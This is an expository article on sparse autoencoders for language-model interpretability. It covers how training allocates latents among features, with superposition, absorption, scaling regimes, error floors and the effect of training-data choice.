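# Allocating Sparse Autoencoder Capacity Across a Model's Features During Training

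## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its capacity consists of

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts that a person can examine one at a time. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers fix the number of parts before training starts. The larger network may well represent more properties than there are parts, in which case only some properties get a part of their own.

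A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers called an activation. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Most of the SAEs described below take their activations from this stream, in the middle layers or later.

### Features and superposition

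A feature is a property that the network represents in its activations, such as the text being in French, a word starting with S, or a passage mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Work on SAEs mostly assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses the familiar example of word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". The assumption probably doesn't hold for every feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) cites work that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles, which no single direction captures.

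A neuron, meaning a single number in a layer, often doesn't stand for a single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles, but when they were mostly absent, it stored more features in overlapping directions.

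The smallest example, which Shi and colleagues work through, stores two features in one number. Let each feature be 0 or 1, and store the first minus the second. A positive value means the first feature is present, and a negative value means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because the stored value is then 0, the same as when neither is. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, this happens once in 10,000 inputs. Features can therefore share a number with few errors when they are rare. Rarity also gives us a chance of separating them again, because each activation combines only a few features from a very long list of possible ones.

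### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE turns that idea into two layers of arithmetic. Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ numbers and $N$ for the number of latents, the SAE's units. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

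Each latent has an encoder direction, which is one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder measures how far the activation points along the latent's encoder direction, adds an offset, and applies a ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. The result $z_i$ is the latent's strength on this token, and the latent "fires" if $z_i$ is above zero. The decoder adds up the decoder directions, weighted by these strengths, to produce $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the original activation. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and $N$ is its width. $N$ is usually much larger than $d$. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

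Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' absolute activations, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct every input by activating hundreds of latents at once in meaningless combinations.

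Researchers care about L0, the number of latents that fire, but the penalty depends on how strongly they fire, so training can lower it by making every latent fire more weakly than it should. Training can also shrink the strengths and lengthen the decoder directions to match, which lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so this rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

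TopK removes the penalty altogether. The encoder computes a score for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest, and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big).$$

With scores of 3.1, 0.4, 2.2 and 0.9 and $k = 2$, the first and third latents fire and the other two don't. The loss is then just the squared error. The researcher chooses the active budget $k$ directly and no longer has to hunt for a $\lambda$ that happens to produce it. Gao and colleagues also found that TopK reconstructs better than the ReLU version at equal sparsity, by a margin that grows with width. (Other selection rules fix only the average count and let it vary from token to token.)

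Training finds whatever directions give a low loss on its data, but neither loss measures whether those directions match the network's own features. As an extreme case, Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a latent for each possible activation, but nobody would learn anything from it.

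### Three resources

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for *SAEBench*, a benchmark covering more than 200 of them. One configuration reads layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and has 65,536 latents with a target of 80 active per token. They trained it on 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large public text collection, in batches of 2,048.

The latents are the obvious resource. There are 65,536 decoder directions, and a latent that represents French text is not available for anything else.

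With eighty active slots per token, only about 0.12% of the dictionary's latents can be active on any one token. If a token's activation contains a hundred features, at least twenty of them must go without a slot or share a latent with another feature, no matter how many latents are unused.

Capacity also includes training examples. Under the losses above, a latent's own weights get a learning signal only from tokens on which it fires. The whole run provides 500 million times 80, or 40 billion, firings. Spread evenly, that would be about 610,000 per latent, or one every 820 tokens. The actual spread is far from even because firing depends on what is in the text. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens offers around 50 examples over the run, which may be too few. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports such a case from a set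 of bird photographs, in which so few birds have purple underparts that, according to the paper, the SAE got too little signal to learn a dedicated latent.

Widening a dictionary can leave each latent with fewer training examples. For SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grows roughly as $N^{0.65}$, where $N$ is the number of latents. A dictionary ten times as wide would then need about 4.5 times as many tokens, and if $k$, the number of latents active per token, stayed the same, each latent would fire less than half as many times on average over training. They note that this trend has to break eventually, because the examples per latent would otherwise approach zero. Templeton and colleagues observe that training compute scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps. Their largest dictionary, for Anthropic's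 Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token.

Allocation is how many latents, and how many active slots, each feature ends up with. It matters because people interpret a dictionary by taking a latent, collecting the texts on which it fires, and working out what those texts have in common. If a feature has no latent, its contribution to the activation either stays in the error, $x - \hat{x}$, or is scattered over latents that mostly respond to other things, so reading every entry in the dictionary won't reveal it. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-latent dictionary. The same gap would be more worrying in a search for, say, deception, where failing to find a latent is weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

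### Dead latents, splitting and absorption

A dead latent is one that does not fire over some long stretch of data, and a dictionary can have several times as many latents as it has live ones. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. An average latent in the 65,536-latent configuration would fire about 12,000 times in that stretch, so a count of zero is not due to chance. About 2% of the latents were dead in their dictionary of one million, 35% at four million and 65% at 34 million, which left roughly 12 million live latents in the largest. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they took no measures against them, and 7% in a 16-million-latent dictionary when they did.

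In feature splitting, several latents divide up what one broader latent could represent. Bricken and colleagues found this with base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, their 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and their 16,384-latent dictionary had many more. Of the three, one preferred letters, one preferred digits, and one was for strings that decode to ordinary text. The last was a real discovery about the model, so splitting isn't always wasteful. But it can also happen when the data has no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, where a dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

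Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a broad latent doesn't fire on some inputs because a narrower latent has taken over its role. The standard example, from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), is the word "short", which starts with S. Let $s$ and $t$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for the word "short". The activation on "short" is $s + t$. A person would want a dictionary in which one latent has decoder direction $s$ and another has $t$. Both latents would fire on "short", and the L1 penalty would be $2\lambda$.

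Now suppose the second latent has decoder direction $s + t$ and the first has encoder direction $s - t$. On "short", the first latent scores $(s - t)\cdot(s + t) = 0$ and does not fire, while the second reconstructs the whole activation by itself. The error is still zero, and the penalty drops to $\lambda$, or to $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$ if decoder directions must have length one. Under TopK, the change instead frees a slot for another latent. The first latent still fires on any other S-word, so someone who checks a few examples will conclude that it detects words starting with S.

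Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on four artificial features that occurred independently, and it recovered all four exactly. When they changed one feature so that it occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbing arrangement instead. In a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they then found a latent that identifies S-words fairly well but doesn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word carries the first-letter information. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains absorption more generally by deriving that, in an optimal dictionary, no latent turns on only while another is active. In the sensible dictionary, the "short" latent turns on only while the S-word latent is active, so that dictionary isn't optimal and better training on the same objective would not recover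 it.

### Measuring effects on the model's predictions

So far we have judged an SAE by how well it reconstructs the activation. The activation matters only because later layers use it to predict the next token, and several quantities measure that use.

The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.25 gives 1.39. The gradient of this loss with respect to an activation is a vector $g$ of the same length as the activation. Each entry of $g$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding number in the activation changes. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the activation changes the loss by about $g \cdot \delta$. One backward pass through the model, the same calculation that ordinary training uses, gives $g$ for every token in a passage.

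This lets us estimate a latent's effect on the loss with little compute. Deleting latent $i$ removes $z_i d_i$ from the reconstruction, where $d_i$ is its decoder direction, so the loss should change by about $-z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$. If the latent fires with strength 3 and $g \cdot d_i$ is $-0.02$, deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.06. The product $z_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$ is the latent's attribution. This estimate is linear, so it can be far off when the latent fires strongly and deleting it changes the reconstruction a lot.

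Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions. If the original model gives token $v$ probability $p_v$, and the model running on the SAE's reconstruction gives it $q_v$, the divergence is $\sum_v p_v \log(p_v / q_v)$, which is zero only when $p_v = q_v$ for every token. It can detect damage that the next-token loss misses. Suppose the original model splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the reconstruction shifts this to 0.25 and 0.75. If the second token comes next, the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.29, but the KL divergence is 0.14.

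Loss added is the rise in average next-token loss when reconstructions replace the activations. Many papers rescale it into "loss recovered", where 100% means no rise and 0% means doing as badly as with an activation of all zeros; Bricken and colleagues report 79% for their main dictionary. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure, yet the loss with the SAE in place matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Loss added avoids this baseline but is still an average over tokens, so a missing feature that raises the loss by 5 units on one token in ten million adds only 0.0000005 to it.

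## How ordinary training divides latents among features

Training an SAE lowers its average loss over tokens. The loss has no term for features, so the division of latents among them is a by-product. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out which division would minimize the average loss. They adapted the calculation from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which concerns neural networks in general.

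### The allocation model

Number the features from most to least frequent. Let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is present on a token, $n_i$ the number of latents that serve it, and $L_i(n_i)$ the average loss it causes on the tokens where it is present, counting both squared error and sparsity penalty. The best allocation minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

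Splitting the loss into one term per feature requires assuming that each latent fires only when one particular feature is present, that its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are orthogonal. By Pythagoras, orthogonality makes the squared error on a whole activation equal to the sum of the squared errors on its features. The sparsity penalty must also be a sum over latents, as the L1 penalty is.

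The orthogonality assumption fails for real activations. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so at most 2,304 directions in it can be mutually orthogonal, and superposition means having more features than that. When features overlap, their errors can add together or cancel out.

Absorption violates the assumption about decoder directions, because the absorbing latent for "short" has decoder direction $s + t$, which lies outside the subspace of the word feature $t$. The loss on "starts with S" then depends on latents that nominally serve other features, and it is no longer clear how many latents each feature has. TopK also couples the features, because they compete for the same $k$ slots on each token.

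The calculation also gives only the best allocation, which training may not reach. In the widest dictionary trained by Templeton and colleagues, moving dead latents to features that had no latent would have lowered the loss.

The simplest case is a feature with a single direction and a strength that varies. One latent can reconstruct it, and a second latent in the same direction adds nothing, so $L_i$ drops with the first latent and then stays flat. Giving feature $i$ its latent lowers the total by $p_i$ times that drop. If the drop is the same for every feature, the best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most frequent features.

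In practice, giving a latent to one feature can reduce the error more than giving it to another. Squared error grows with the square of a feature's strength, so a feature three times as strong as another can get a latent while occurring roughly a ninth as often. Ordinary training doesn't account for a feature's importance to the model's predictions, though methods described later do so by weighting the error terms.

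### Features that can use many latents

Some features, such as the circle of weekdays, occupy more than one dimension. Researchers call such a feature a manifold, the mathematical term for a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found smooth manifolds for ages, temperatures, colours and other concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model uses these manifolds, as its output probabilities changed smoothly when the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday".

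An SAE can reconstruct a circle in two ways. It can span the circle's plane with four latents, two for each axis, since a latent can't take negative values. Most points on the circle then need two active latents. Or it can spread many latents around the circle, each reconstructing a short arc by itself. This uses more of the dictionary but only one active latent per token, and each added latent shortens the arcs and reduces the error.

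Suppose, then, that each feature's loss falls as a power of the number of latents it has, $L_i(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$. A large $\beta$ means that the loss falls quickly with the first few latents. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't help, so the last latent must be worth the same everywhere. Its worth to feature $i$ is the rate at which $p_i n_i^{-\beta}$ falls, and setting that equal to a constant $\mu$ gives

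$$\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n_i \propto p_i^{\,1/(1+\beta)}.$$

Suppose training divides 100 latents among three features with frequencies 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. If $\beta = 1$, each feature's share is proportional to the square root of its frequency, which gives about 71, 22 and 7 latents. The most frequent feature is 100 times as common as the rarest but gets only ten times as many latents. If $\beta = 0.05$, the shares are almost proportional to frequency, and the split becomes 89, 10 and 1.

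A language model has an enormous number of features, so the outcome depends on how quickly their frequencies fall off. Michaud and colleagues assume another power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Combining the two gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

At some rank $i_c$, $n_i$ falls to one. Features beyond that rank get no latent, so the dictionary covers $i_c$ features. The total number of latents is then about $\sum_{i \le i_c} (i_c/i)^{\gamma}$.

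If $\alpha < \beta$, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum is about $i_c/(1-\gamma)$, so the number of features covered grows in proportion to $N$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, $\gamma$ is 0.75 and the dictionary covers one feature for every four latents at any width. Michaud and colleagues call this regime benign.

If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1, and the features at the top of the list take a fixed share of the dictionary however wide it gets. The number of features covered grows only as $N^{1/\gamma}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, $1/\gamma$ is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide covers five times as many features. In a simulation of this pathological regime, 100 million latents covered only about 3 million features. The exponents need not be extreme for this to happen, since a $\gamma$ of about 1.09 produces the same ratio in the formula above.

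The training loss follows a smooth power law in both regimes, falling as $N^{-\alpha}$ in the benign one and as $N^{-\beta}$ in the pathological one, so a smooth curve does not rule out the pathological regime. The measured exponent is the smaller of the two. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues' fit gives an exponent of 0.181 with 50 active latents. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted exponents to 844 public SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and came within about 0.03 of that value at the same relative depth. Under the allocation model, an exponent of 0.18 could be $\alpha$ in a dictionary that keeps learning new features, or $\beta$ in one that mostly doesn't.

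### Which regime applies to real SAEs

To find out, one would need both exponents. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate each of them and left the question open.

To estimate $\beta$, they trained SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time. Some were hollow hyperspheres, whose points all lie at the same distance from the origin in a space of several dimensions. On these, the loss fell slowly as they added latents, and for the higher-dimensional spheres it kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the slope gave a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05.

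Then they let the distance from the origin vary, and the loss levelled off at about $2d$ latents, where $d$ is the number of dimensions the feature occupies, probably because the SAE had by then learned one latent for each direction along each axis. They got the same result with JumpReLU, a version of the encoder in which each latent has its own learned threshold, on points whose distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.

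A likely explanation is that whether the encoder makes a latent fire depends on the activation's length as well as its angle. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.5. An activation of length 0.5 makes it fire only if it points exactly in the latent's direction, but an activation of length 2 makes it fire from anywhere within about 75 degrees. The same threshold therefore covers a small patch of the manifold where activations are short and a large patch where they are long, so dividing the manifold into small pieces stops working.

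Features in real networks vary in strength. Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the strongest argument against the pathological regime, because once $L_i$ levels off, the remaining latents can only lower the loss by covering other features. They add that a low-dimensional manifold may still ripple through many dimensions of the activation space, and they don't know how SAEs would handle that.

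A single $\beta$ for all features is also a simplification. Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds, varying dimension and curvature independently. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with SAE width, and curvature explained 9%. A real model presumably has a mixture of manifolds, and some would take up many more latents than others.

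The estimate of $\alpha$ has a more basic problem. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in each of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, the public collection that Zaher and colleagues also used, by how often they fire. On logarithmic axes, the slope of firing frequency against rank between the 100th and 10,000th latents was −0.74 for the narrower SAE and −0.57 for the wider one. They concluded that $\alpha$ would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents and features corresponded one to one.

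However, by the paper's own definition the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the two values of $\alpha$ are −0.26 and −0.43. This correction reverses the conclusion, because a negative $\alpha$ puts $\gamma$ below 1 for every positive $\beta$, which is the benign regime. The SAE would be in the pathological regime if $\alpha$ were 0.5 or more and $\beta$ were 0.05.

The corrected numbers aren't a safe basis for optimism either. The frequencies $p_i$ add up to the average number of features present on a token. With a slope shallower than −1, that sum grows without limit as the list gets longer, so the slope must steepen somewhere or the list must end. What happens to rare features depends on that part of the list.

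Latents' firing frequencies are also a poor substitute for feature frequencies when features are divided among several latents. In the example of three features with 71, 22 and 7 latents, if one of a feature's latents fires each time the feature is present, the latents fire on about 0.14%, 0.045% and 0.014% of tokens. These frequencies span only a factor of ten, compared with a factor of 100 for the features themselves, so someone looking at the latents would underestimate how quickly the features become rare.

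Michaud and colleagues suggest one other way to estimate $\alpha$, which they call highly speculative. If a language model improves with size because it learns ever rarer features, the exponent of its scaling law should reflect how feature frequencies fall off. Published exponents for language models are 0.07 and 0.34. Both are above 0.05, the value of $\beta$ on hollow spheres, but would be well below $\beta$ if most manifolds stop benefiting from additional latents after the first few.

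### Looking for crowded manifolds

If hundreds of latents in a finished dictionary share one low-dimensional manifold, many of them should have a neighbour that points in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues measured this in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. Nearest neighbours were closer than they would be for random directions, but few latents had an extremely close one. Some of the SAEs contained between 10 and 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In one SAE with 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of every such live latent was dead over more than 250 million tokens. Many of these live latents fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether training had begun to crowd latents onto a manifold there and then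 left the closest ones dead.

In an SAE trained on Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, a meaningful fraction of the latents had very close neighbours. These latents may only be duplicates of one another, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage.

The Gemma result rules out less if the manifolds have more dimensions. A hundred latents spaced evenly around a circle are 3.6 degrees apart, so neighbours have a similarity of 0.998. But if 10,000 directions lie at random on a sphere in eight-dimensional space, a typical nearest neighbour has a similarity of only about 0.94, and even spacing would lower it. The check could therefore miss the spheres that took the most latents in the artificial experiments.

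Bhalla and colleagues took the three latents most involved in representing each of colours, days and temperatures, and tested whether various similarity measures could sort the nine latents into the right three groups. Decoder cosine similarity failed, while measures based on which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, did much better.

Bhalla and colleagues also measured how SAEs represent manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B, using five types of SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful, and tracked how much of the variation the selected latents explained. The explained variation kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. On the manifold of years, for example, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, firing every ten years, and others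 that responded to the decade. They call this dilution, meaning that the latents overlap, are partly redundant, and form neither a compact set of axes nor a clean division into patches.

This is direct evidence that ordinary training uses more latents on some manifolds than are needed to span them. It is still unclear how much this crowds out other features, since a manifold that uses thirty latents where five would do takes up little of a dictionary of 65,536. The pathological regime arises only if frequent manifolds keep taking up more latents as the dictionary grows.

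### Frequency and presence in the dictionary

The best-supported part of the model is also the simplest, that frequent features get latents first. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt ending in the concept's name, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Sonnet write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept. They estimated how common each concept was by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data.

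Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The chance of having one rose along an S-shaped curve as frequency increased, and wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. If this trend holds, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

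Templeton and colleagues suggest a connection with Zipf's law, under which the millionth most common item is a tenth as common as the hundred-thousandth. If features follow this law and each gets one latent, the rarest feature in a dictionary of $N$ latents has a frequency proportional to $1/N$, which matches what they observed.

The pathological regime can produce nearly the same threshold. In the allocation formula, the frequency of the rarest feature covered is proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the benign regime and $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the pathological one. The first is close to $1/N$ when $\alpha$ is close to zero, and the second is close to $1/N$ when $\beta$ is 0.05, the value found on hollow spheres. Three dictionaries whose numbers of live latents differ by a factor of about 12 aren't enough to distinguish the two regimes.

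The frequency counts were also rough. A search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. Sonnet and the SAE were trained on almost the same mix of text, so a rare concept may lack a latent because the SAE had few examples of it or because Sonnet represents it weakly. Changing the SAE's training data while leaving the model unchanged is one way to separate these explanations. People also do this to get latents for rare features.

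A dictionary can represent a concept through a combination of latents, even if no single latent is dedicated to it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by firing a latent for large non-capital cities together with one for places in New York state, although their test would count the city as absent.

*Position* (2025), a paper urging researchers to prioritise features that reappear when they retrain an SAE, tests SAEs on artificial data, where the true frequencies are known. The features came in clusters with very unequal frequencies. Almost all the latents went to the most frequent clusters, leaving a negligible share for the long tail of rare ones. The SAEs recovered features well only in clusters at the very top of the frequency range. Because the data didn't come from a model, the result can't be explained by a model failing to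 learn the rare features, so unequal frequency alone is enough to leave them with too few latents.

### Error that extra width does not remove

Gao and colleagues found that their measurements of reconstruction error fit a power law better when they added a constant, an amount of error that remains at any dictionary width. This suggests that widening the dictionary would not be enough to capture every missing feature. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) investigated what the leftover error consists of. They call the variation that SAEs fail to explain "dark matter".

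For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 60 active latents, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}.$$

This gives 31% unexplained at 16,384 latents and 22% at about a million, so a dictionary 64 times as wide removes less than a third of the error. The floor is 18.6%, so widening the dictionary without limit would remove only about three more percentage points.

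Engels and colleagues then split the SAE's error vector into a part that a linear map can predict from the original activation and a remainder. They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. A missing feature leaves an error equal to its direction times its strength. If features are nearly orthogonal, a linear map can estimate that strength from the activation and reproduce the error, so missing features should end up in the predictable part.

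About half of the error was linearly predictable. The rest, called nonlinear error, made up about 12% of the variance in the Gemma 2 9B layer and stayed roughly constant as width grew with the number of active latents held fixed. Extra latents therefore reduced only the linearly predictable part, which is where the missing features should be.

Two further experiments support the idea that the nonlinear part contains few ordinary features. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE on the nonlinear error alone, it had a higher loss and less interpretable latents than one trained on the linear error. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents on each token reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause. The nonlinear error still matters to the model, since putting it back into the reconstruction or taking it out changed the next-token loss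 roughly in proportion to the error's size.

Curvature may account for some of the remaining error. Any combination of a fixed set of $k$ latents lies in a flat subspace, and a curved manifold bends away from it. In Zaher and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, curvature was the best predictor of the error left at the largest width they trained. It explained 51% of the variation in that error, while the number of dimensions explained 23%. SAEs reconstructed the completely flat manifolds almost perfectly. In the Gemma models, Zaher and colleagues could estimate an error floor at only six layers. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and dimension had higher floors, which is consistent with the explanation but only weak evidence for it.

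Some of the flattening in these curves could also come from incomplete training. Zaher and colleagues note that the training budget in Gemma Scope varies with width, so the wider SAEs may be further from convergence than the narrower ones.

Engels and colleagues also compared the errors token by token. Multiplying a small SAE's errors by a single constant predicted the errors of much larger SAEs well, so a 16,000-latent dictionary and a million-latent dictionary reconstruct mostly the same tokens badly. The comparison used about 247,000 tokens, so a feature that occurs once in a million tokens would hardly affect it, even if covering that feature removed all the error on the tokens where it occurs.

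### What a wider dictionary adds

Templeton and colleagues found that their larger dictionaries had both more latents for features the smallest one already had and latents for new features. A San Francisco latent in the one-million-latent dictionary became two latents at four million and eleven at 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

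In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tried to count the two kinds of latent. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of any latent in a smaller SAE. They called the latent "novel" if that similarity was at most 0.7 and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise.

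They then copied the latents of the 1,536-latent SAE into the 768-latent SAE one at a time and measured the reconstruction error. Copying lowered the error for 628 of the 657 novel latents, but for only 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents. The other 598 reconstruction latents raised the error because the smaller SAE already represented their information and the copy added it a second time. Adding all 657 novel latents at once reduced the error by almost 10%.

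One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". On tokens where the "make sure" latent fires, each SAE's error is above its usual level, by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and 0.29 in the larger one.

These counts suggest that most of the added width went to new directions. The larger SAE had 768 more latents than the smaller one, and 657 of its latents were novel. Its other 879 latents resembled ones in the smaller SAE, which had 768 in total. But both SAEs are tiny, and returns diminish quickly as width grows. Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 latents lowered the squared error by 18%, while doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 lowered it by about 5%.

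A novel direction may not be a new feature. Bussmann and Leask describe the 0.7 threshold as somewhat arbitrary. Latents that cover different patches of a high-dimensional manifold can easily fall below it, and each would also lower the error when copied into the smaller SAE, so the test would count finer coverage of an old manifold as novel. In a comment on the same work, Bussmann and Leask describe a case where the relationship between coarse and fine latents is visible. The 768-latent SAE has one latent for weekdays, while the 49,152-latent SAE has latents for individual days, and the weekday latent is close to their average.

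They then built a dictionary from only novel latents. Starting with the 768-latent SAE, they went through the larger SAEs in order, added each latent whose similarity to every latent already collected was below 0.7, and retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens. The resulting dictionary had 40,214 latents and a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304.

The comparison doesn't show that ordinary training wastes more than half of its width, because the stitched dictionaries use many more active latents per token. One with 10,485 latents had an average of 110 active, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar width. Extra active latents reduce the error whether or not the dictionary contains anything new. The reconstruction latents that Bussmann and Leask left out can also lower the training loss, since one specific latent can replace several general ones and so reduce the penalty.

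In a later version of this work, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that no SAE width gives each feature exactly one latent, and that the right width depends on the task. Smaller SAEs are incomplete because larger ones contain novel latents, but larger SAEs are not made of basic units either. An SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE often broke them down into combinations of directions that resembled the latents of a smaller dictionary.

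*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports a more encouraging result for two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. As the SAEs grew, more features stayed stable from one size to the next, and the high-level ones remained while finer ones appeared. This is consistent with the stitching results, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's features and add new ones while still using many of its latents for finer versions of the features it kept.

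## Choosing the activations to train on

Frequent features get latents first, so the most direct way to get a latent for a rare feature is to make that feature more common in the SAE's training data. Whoever trains the SAE can choose data that differs from the text the model was trained on.

Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of web text. A training run of 500 million tokens contains it 0.5 times on average and has a 61% chance of not containing it at all. If the concept's share of the data rises a thousandfold, the expected number of occurrences rises to 500.

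An increase that large is possible only when the concept is concentrated in one kind of text. Suppose it appears once per million tokens in one domain and nowhere else, and that domain makes up 0.1% of web text. Training only on the domain then gives the 500 occurrences, and training on an even mixture of the domain and web text gives 250. If the domain made up 10% of web text, training only on it would increase the concept's frequency just tenfold.

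Five hundred occurrences may still be too few. If the threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured holds here, a concept needs about 7,000 occurrences in this run to have an even chance of getting a latent in a dictionary with 65,536 live latents. Reaching that number would require choosing text that features the concept or comes from a narrower domain.

### Chat features that web text leaves out

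Refusal is a good test of how much an SAE's training data matters, because researchers can compute a direction for refusal without an SAE. They average a chat model's activations at the end of harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model refuse much less often.

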